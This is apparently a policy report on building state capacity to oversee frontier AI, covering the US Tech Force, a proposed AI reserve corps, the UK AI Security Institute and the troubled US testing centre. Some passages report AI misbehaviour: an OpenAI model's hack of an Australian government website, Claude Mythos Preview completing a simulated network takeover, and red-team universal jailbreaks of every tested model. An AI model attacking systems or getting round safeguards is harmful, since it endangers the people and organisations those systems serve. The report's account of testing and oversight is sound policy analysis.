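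| 2026 | Progress towards the goal of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| April | More than 700 vetted candidates; some offers made |
| May | About 200 hired, of whom about 10 had started work |
| June | About 60 had started |
| November | About 500 had started |

Finding good candidates was not the main difficulty. FedScoop reports that the pool OPM shared with agencies in April included 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists. Eric Sidle, the housing department's chief information officer, praised the screening and said he would hire 50 to 100 of the candidates if he could.

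Most of the delay came after an agency had chosen someone. The background check began once HR staff had made an offer, and Sidle's department had only just reached that stage in May. Recruits who passed then went through onboarding, which the Energy Department's chief information officer described as lengthy. In May the programme's director expected more than 100 people to have started by June, but only about 60 had. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, also blamed veterans' preference for the delay. His public post about it led to him being put on administrative leave, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*.

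By November the programme had reached half its goal in just under a year, which is respectable for federal hiring. But it had replaced only about one in forty of the technology employees who left in 2025, generally with less experienced people. Its main purpose is to modernise government software. Its recruits may help an agency use AI well, but few are likely to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

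Tech Force also borrows managers from technology companies, which isn't possible under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The managers take unpaid leave and can keep company shares they have been promised but don't yet own. By June, 37 companies had joined as partners, including OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. This part of the programme was still very small in May, with about 15 managers in the pipeline and the first about to start.

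### A reserve for crises

None of these routes is fast enough for an emergency that lasts days or weeks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, which the Institute for Law and AI has also published. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A dedicated government office recruits specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits.
2. Their security vetting starts at once. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence often takes a year or more.
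3. Reservists keep their ordinary jobs and attend joint exercises with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year.
4. In a crisis, the office calls them up as "special government employees", who can serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules.
5. When the crisis ends, they go back to their employers.

The government can already bring in outside experts, but each method has a limit. Secondments aren't open to company employees. Agencies can hire consultants from companies, but they can't do regular employees' work. Schedule A appointments cover a wider range of work, but the government has to pay the full salary.

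A reserve should be fairly cheap. Suppose it had 200 members, each paid for six days of exercises a year at the top basic rate on the General Schedule, about $163,000 a year. Their pay would total around $750,000 a year. Top Secret clearances cost more than $5,000 each, adding at least $1 million at the start. Employing the same 200 people full time would cost more than $32 million a year in salaries, assuming they accepted those salaries. The estimate for the reserve leaves out the office's own staff and the cost of running realistic exercises, which could easily exceed the reservists' pay.

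The harder problem is that the reservists might not come. In a crisis caused by a stolen or malfunctioning model, AI companies would want their own security experts working on it for them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy acknowledges this conflict and suggests job protection like that of military reservists. That would protect those who came, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to stay with their employer. Reservists from the company whose model caused the crisis would also have a conflict of interest, but they might be the only people who understood the model.

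Only US citizens can get a security clearance, which also limits the pool. The Department of Homeland Security could host a reserve and has the most relevant emergency powers, but several researchers at frontier companies told the institute that they would be less likely to join one there. The US testing centre, another possible host, has expertise in the subject but is small and already has a heavy workload.

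The 250 examiners sent to Dallas in 1986 are an encouraging precedent, because the thrifts stopped taking extra risks after the examiners arrived. But they were already bank examiners, with legal powers and a shared way of working. Former officials warned the institute that civilian reservists from different organisations could be confused about who was in charge, which is why the proposal emphasises exercises so heavily. A reserve would probably be worth its cost if the government already had a permanent team able to direct it. Without such a team, the government would spend the first days of a crisis explaining to 200 experts what it needed from them.

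### What governments gain and lose

The strongest argument for temporary staff is that knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left an AI company last month knows which tests its engineers trust and which they ignore. After four years in government, the same person may know much less about current models. Regular turnover keeps the government's knowledge current, as long as new people keep arriving. Temporary staff also cost the government less, particularly when a university or a nonprofit pays their salaries.

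However, every newcomer has to learn the job. Setting up a new employee's computer and access to files normally takes a few weeks, and learning who decides what takes longer. If that adds up to three months, a ten-month fellow spends 30% of the placement getting started, compared with 12.5% for someone on a two-year term and about 3% for an official who stays eight years. An office that takes a new ten-month fellow every year loses those three months every year. Security vetting can add to the delay, since a one-year fellow who needs a Top Secret clearance might receive it only as the fellowship ends.

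When a fellow leaves, what they learned may be lost. A team of three Digital Corps fellows merged two older websites into the current FedRAMP.gov, where agencies look up cloud services, and improved its search. The fellows estimate that the redesign increased engaged sessions per user by 180%. A permanent colleague can keep the website running, but fellows would find it harder to pass on what they know about people and organisations, such as why the finance ministry blocked last year's proposal or which company's safety reports need closer checking.

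Fixed terms suit work that has an end, such as building a new test for a model or setting up an evaluation team. They are much less suited to the slow work of carrying a rule through several departments, because the person who understands the compromises behind it may leave before it takes effect. Offering a permanent job at the end, as the Digital Corps does, keeps some of that knowledge in government, but people who stay gradually lose touch with AI companies.

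### Placement is not influence

Nearly all the evidence above is about where people work, but the theory of change also requires that their presence lead to different decisions.

The five TechCongress fellows who became congressional staff in 2025 have real responsibilities. One advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres, and another handles export controls on emerging technology for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. People in such jobs have the chance to influence policy, but we can't tell from their duties how often they do.

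Critics, like supporters, sometimes assume that placing fellows in government brings influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* treats Horizon's placements as a source of power for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much work on AI risk. The article mentions Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, which raised concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China, but a fellow may draft a letter raising such concerns without having changed the senator's mind. The article also cites a source close to Horizon who said that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, which makes it harder to predict the direction of any influence they have.

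A lottery could provide better evidence. If more congressional offices asked for a fellow than a programme could supply, the programme could choose at random among equally suitable offices. A year later, researchers could compare the offices that got a fellow with those that didn't. They could ask engineers to review each office's AI bills and hearing questions for technical errors, without telling them which offices had fellows. They could also check whether the offices without a fellow had hired someone similar. TechCongress has cohorts of about 15, so it would need to run the lottery for several years to get meaningful results, and fellows would have less choice over where they worked.

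## How did the UK build its AI Security Institute, and what has it achieved?

Nobody has run such a lottery, so evidence that technical staff change government decisions has to come from individual cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is probably the most informative case. It grew from almost nothing in three years, and it publishes enough dated results that outsiders can compare them with what ministers did next.

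### From one researcher to more than a hundred

In April 2023 the British government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he recalls that the technology department, DSIT, employed just one AI researcher when he arrived.

After 11 weeks, the taskforce said its researchers had 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, and that by this measure it had increased state capacity tenfold (Computer Weekly, *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*, 2023). A tenfold increase from one researcher doesn't take many people, and years of experience measure expertise, not state capacity.

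Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the permanent institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, where 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety tests. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release. It now has over 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams, according to its website.

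### What the design choices contributed

The government made most of its design choices at about the same time, so nobody can measure their effects separately. But the purpose of each choice is fairly clear, and so are some of the drawbacks.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's backing gave the taskforce access to both the AI companies and the civil service. The Indian Express traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The taskforce's first director, Ollie Ilott, had led the domestic side of Sunak's private office, so it had someone who knew government procedure from the start. Although the project was closely tied to Sunak, it continued after he lost the 2024 election, first under Keir Starmer and then under Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026.

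Hogarth, an outside chair, knew the AI industry but also had a conflict of interest. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026. A government can't count on finding many industry insiders willing to give up their shares.

The £100 million was available before the taskforce had a team, so it could offer its first recruits resources as well as a plan. It aimed to give public researchers what they would have had at a leading AI company. It also hired senior people early. Yarin Gal, an Oxford academic, was the first research director. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, joined after him. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that hiring senior people first makes sense because people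 who have already done frontier research can recognise good candidates and judge what a company tells them. Flexible hiring rules and a pay allowance helped later recruitment, though some staff still turned down multimillion-dollar packages to join.

Ties to the intelligence agencies gave the institute knowledge that few academics have. To test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, researchers need to know what that person would find difficult, and much of that is secret. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, later ran the institute as interim director.

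These ties became closer in February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and a joint team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. It also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where these systems carry significant risks. DSIT maintained that the work wouldn't change, but the institute's stated remit became narrower, so the government needs to find expertise on bias elsewhere.

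The institute publishes many of its results and gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. But it keeps a lot of research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can assess only part of its work. Its main public survey of AI capabilities deliberately makes no policy recommendations. This probably helps it stay on good terms with both companies and ministers, but it leaves others to work out what the government should do.

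The UK government's founding document gave the institute the job of informing policy and supplying technical tools for regulation, but the institute has never had regulatory powers. Developers can therefore show it unfinished models without giving evidence to a body that could fine them, but they can also refuse to share their models.

### Reconciling the funding figures

Published figures for the institute's funding vary widely, mainly because they cover different periods.

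| Amount | Announced or reported | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | Initial funding for the taskforce |
| £240 million | June 2025 | Several years, under the government's Spending Review |
| £66 million | On the institute's website | One financial year |
| £360 million | May 2026 | Period not stated |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Additional money; period not stated |

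Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports the £240 million. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so this comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year, a range that includes the institute's figure of £66 million. The two amounts, which Mint mentions side by side, probably describe the same level of spending rather than separate grants.

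The Indian Express does not break down its £360 million figure. The original £100 million and the £240 million add up to £340 million, so £360 million may be the total committed since 2023, including some smaller sums. The £240 million and the £120 million also add up to £360 million, but this seems to be a coincidence, because the newspaper published its figure in May and HM Treasury did not announce the extra £120 million until October, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

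Spending the new money evenly over three years would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%, to £106 million, while spending it all in one year would nearly triple that year's budget. Even before the increase, the institute's budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

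The increase shows that ministers valued the institute, but its test results may not have been the reason. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, including an OpenAI model's hack of an Australian government website. The same Budget gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate such incidents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

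### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of a UK AISI test being put to use began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not release the model to the public because it feared people would use it to find and exploit security flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings on 13 April.

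In one exercise, Mythos Preview had to take over a simulated company network through a 32-step attack that the AI Security Institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. The model failed a second exercise involving industrial equipment, although a newer version later completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

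Two days after the institute published its findings, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter that AI models were starting to do work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). According to The Record, the letter cited the institute's finding that Mythos was better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before.

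The finding also reached Ofcom, the communications regulator, which has legal powers. In *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications*, Natalie Black of Ofcom referred companies that run essential services to the institute's evaluation. She told them to follow official security advice and said that Ofcom would be in touch to check their progress.

The institute learned what the model could do, and ministers were using the findings within days. What changed because of this is less clear. The institute advised installing security updates, controlling access and keeping good logs, which were already standard precautions. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies fixed their systems any faster. Anthropic had announced its restrictions before the institute published anything, so the published findings can't have caused them.

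The institute's evaluation let ministers cite a test by their own staff, including the test's limits. Without it, they might well have still sent a warning based on Anthropic's announcement, but they would have had to rely on a company's description of its own product, and a company can gain from exaggerating how powerful its model is. Some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, warned at the time that early claims about Mythos could overstate the immediate threat.

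### Safeguards and the pace of progress

The institute affects AI companies more directly through its "red team", which attacks models to find ways around their safeguards and tells the developers what it finds. In a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies then try to fix the problem and report back.

DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, summarises two years of this work. The institute's team took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The team could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

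Companies have therefore changed their products because of particular findings. It is unknown how much of the 40-fold improvement is due to the institute, since developers also have their own red teams and hear from other outside testers. Companies also made these decisions themselves, whereas the theory of change is about better decisions by governments. A company's voluntary fix may not change government policy.

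Repeated testing has also shown the government how quickly AI is improving. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and the institute couldn't tell whether they were the start of a new trend or a one-time jump.

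A government that tested one model and then disbanded its team would have planned for the slower rate. It is hard to trace a particular decision to the new estimate, but an official deciding how soon hospitals need better cyber defences would want to know it.

### The November 2026 letter

The institute's most visible influence on a political leader came from a letter to Burnham in late November 2026, parts of which he read to a parliamentary committee. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times.

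Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and gave it new work. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and that Britain will share its expertise with other countries. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when he hosts the G20 leaders in November 2027.

This was a large change for the prime minister. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. It also quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who attributes the change to both the letter and the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

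The attack probably explains the timing of Burnham's remarks better than their content. An attack on a benefits system is a reason to improve cyber defences, but it gives a prime minister little reason to talk about AI that builds its own successors, a concern that was central to the letter. He could have heard the same warning when he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but he quoted the institute in Parliament, which suggests he at least found it the more useful authority.

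The plans he announced still relied on AI developers' cooperation. He asked them to be transparent and to work with the institute on the standards, but didn't legally require them to do either.

### Access by consent

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that very few organisations besides the institute had been able to use Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same.

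The September dispute showed how quickly that position could weaken. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Later that month, after the reported White House request to withhold new models, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model.

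By mid-October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said the UK government had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" access, including at meetings in Scotland and New York, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that a White House ban was reversed after Narayan lobbied against it. The accounts differ on how much access Britain had lost, but either way Narayan, who attends Cabinet, spent weeks securing it.

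A company's refusal to share evidence is often a warning sign, but if its own government asked it to withhold a model, no one can tell from the refusal whether the model is dangerous.

A British law requiring access would help if a developer refused for commercial reasons. It would help much less if the United States barred the developer from sharing the model, as it briefly did in June 2026, when export restrictions kept foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company would then have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain. The September dispute is therefore a weaker argument for legislation than it seems, and Britain would need good relations with Washington even with such a law.

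Access can also be shallow. The Indian Express reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, but the institute's website describes "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general but withhold the details. In that case, the researchers can test how a finished model behaves, but may struggle to explain why or to predict how the next one will behave.

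### Reorganisation and departures

Burnham abolished DSIT when he took office on 20 July 2026. Most of its work went to an enlarged business department, and the institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

The same office houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is not directly connected to the 2023 taskforce. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reports that Narayan leads it and that it answers to him and to the head of the civil service. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic. The taskforce is meant to use AI to improve public services and to speed up AI adoption, and the government says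 it will draw on the example of the Vaccine Taskforce.

The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, which should help its findings reach him quickly. It also put the institute in the same office as a unit whose job is to spread the use of AI. If the institute's tests gave reason to delay a model that the taskforce wanted for public services, the two could disagree. DSIT had to balance the same aims, but the government has published few details of how the taskforce will do so.

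Reorganisation can also drive out staff. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when they face "random" reorganisations. It also quotes Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, calling the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that setting up a new department costs at least £15 million, and that lost productivity costs far more.

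The institute soon lost one of its most important leaders, though apparently for unrelated reasons. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, left both full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

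Leung was unusually hard to replace because she could take a test result from the laboratory to Downing Street herself. The government planned to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". Other senior posts have also changed hands. Ilott was director in 2023, Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, and de Zoete and Burnikell held the post by November. Gal, the first research director, is no longer listed among the leaders on the institute's website.

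The institute has so far kept producing major evaluations through these changes. But many of its technical staff are on two-year appointments, so it has to keep recruiting to stay the same size. When the person who decides which results to trust leaves at the same time as the person who knows whom to call, the institute loses their judgment and contacts as well as two members of staff.

### Should the institute have legal powers?

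The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. After winning the election, Labour planned a bill that would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. More than a year later, it had not introduced one. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. A minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

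By August 2026, the government had become more open to regulation. Narayan said he would consider requiring testing before release if regulation became the right way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. In October he told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, pointed out that his plans created no new regulatory power, set no timetable and placed no obligation on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports both statements.

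People who want legislation disagree about what the institute should become. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making it the regulator and having it enforce a ban on developing AI smarter than people. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body instead.

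Two parliamentary committees have asked for a separate regulator or oversight body. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single independent body, established in law, that could set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

The House of Commons business and science committee set out a more detailed plan in November. It wants a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a model's release. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk society should accept. The committee listed ten weaknesses in the current system, including no legal power to see models and no compulsory incident reporting, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls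 for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

The argument for making the institute the regulator is that it already has the experts. A new regulator would have to compete for the same few people, and might hire them from the institute. In bank supervision, the examiners who changed how thrifts behaved had both the knowledge and the legal authority to act on it.

But a regulator spends much of its time on enforcement cases, appeals and guidance, and researchers who joined to study frontier models may not stay for that. If the institute became a regulator, developers would also have more reason to involve lawyers before showing it an early model or admitting a weakness. The institute's red team depends on companies being fairly open about what they have fixed.

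For these reasons, the Commons committee's division of work seems the better option, if the law also gives the institute a right to test models. Without that right, the regulator would depend on evidence that a company could refuse to provide. The regulator would also need its own technical staff. They wouldn't have to repeat the institute's tests, but they would need to understand the results well enough to defend a decision to delay a release, probably in court against a company with far more engineers.

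## Why has the US testing centre struggled to keep its leaders and its independence?

Most frontier models come from American companies, but the US body that tests them is smaller and less stable than Britain's. The Commerce Department's testing centre has had three names since 2023, and it lost two heads in 2026. In June of that year, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. It has still survived a change of president and kept testing models throughout.

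### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute voluntarily.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the centre's tasks, which include much of its old work. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks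 or with biological and chemical weapons.

Lutnick's list also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A body that defends American AI companies abroad has some reason to be lenient with them at home, although there is no public evidence that the centre has been.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre more work. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, counts 17 tasks and reports that the centre was recruiting engineers, biologists and cyber experts for offices in Washington and San Francisco. One task was to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and to publish the results where appropriate.

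The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from an order that President Trump signed in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The change looks cosmetic, since the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page opens with the same wording as Lutnick's, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

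### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he was gone within days. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

Accounts of Burns's removal differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and the only reason it quotes is a decision to move in a different direction. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials blamed the feud with Anthropic.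 MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

These accounts are partly compatible, since someone can be a few days into a job and still be onboarding. They differ on who made the decision and why, and the evidence on motive comes from unnamed officials. If the Post's account is right, nobody at the White House had checked the candidate's most recent employer before he started.

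Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, would have had to judge the models of Anthropic and its rivals, which is a reasonable concern. The government could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. Removing him probably did more damage than that would have, because most people with the technical background for the job have worked at one of a few companies, any of which could be out of favour with the government by the time a candidate starts.

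His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement, quoted by Mitchell, called him the next director and didn't mention that. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, refers to reports that the White House had "ousted" both men, but also writes that Fall resigned. No public evidence settles whether Fall was forced out.

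Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the centre while continuing to run NIST. Commerce said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later there still wasn't one, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The technical work seems to have suffered less than the leadership. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. The Associated Press mentions later departures but doesn't say how many.

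### Little say in the June decisions

The centre's weak position in government showed in June 2026, when the administration imposed its brief export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Fall was briefed on its abilities. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but it came out of a contest between people with access to the president, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. The centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence.

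This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't see what the briefing contained. But Transformer also cites the published safety reports for Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which list several weaknesses found by the UK AI Security Institute and none found by the US centre. The companies may have left out some of the centre's findings, perhaps because they were secret.

### What the centre stopped publishing

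The first sign of trouble over publication came in May 2026, when White House officials told the centre to remove from its website an announcement of testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It isn't clear whether this affected the agreements themselves.

On 2 June, Executive Order 14409 gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order had set up a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

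There is a case for secrecy, since the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a civilian standards agency does, and a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But companies, researchers and foreign governments also used the centre's reports. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let publication resume "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

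The Associated Press's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was slightly too broad. In July the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Under its new name, the centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. A draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task, is open for comment until February 2027, according to NIST.

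The centre still publishes guidance on how to test models but rarely releases its own test results. Khanna notes that its latest evaluations of Chinese models also left out propaganda and censorship, although the administration had asked for them to be covered in its own Action Plan.

### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article doesn't identify the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

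Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money.

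The June decisions give the second view some support. The centre was distant from the White House, and people close to the president made the decisions without paying it much attention. Britain's institute has also kept publishing major evaluations since it moved into the prime minister's office, so being close to a leader doesn't by itself stop a technical unit from publishing.

Formal distance from the White House hadn't protected the centre much either. The White House had reportedly removed a director and stopped publication while the centre officially answered to NIST and the Commerce Department. An informal line to the White House may therefore add less political control than critics fear.

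The arrangement's informality is a separate problem. A legislature can later ask who gave a formal instruction and why, whether it came from a minister or an agency head, but if a White House aide telephones an engineer and asks them to soften a paragraph, there may be no record, and the engineer may not know whether they can refuse. As for the promised benefits, the centre's annual allocation was still $10 million when the Associated Press described the arrangement.

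### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, days after AI executives agreed to a voluntary safety pact at the White House. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it answers directly to Trump and Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office.

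The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter also has it consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

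The force could use the centre's work or compete with it. Clayton's group will need advice on whether a proposed standard for advanced models can be tested, and the centre's staff are well placed to give it. Kupor's office could also help the centre hire. But none of the force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, and the June order had already given some of the centre's work to security agencies.

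The safety pact makes the centre's role harder to define. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, but the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. If private auditors test the models and intelligence agencies assess the most dangerous abilities, the centre's purpose is unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, raised the same doubt with the Associated Press.

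Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, objected that the force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. The president created it by announcement, and he or a successor could end it the same way.

### Ten million dollars and H.R. 9363

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the financial years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each year's money would pay 51 people at the top of the General Schedule, the federal pay scale, and leave nothing for computing power. A loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects, adds $10 million over two years. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the centre's, while the Associated Press reported eight times.

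In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a graduate degree in AI, introduced H.R. 9363, a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, with $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

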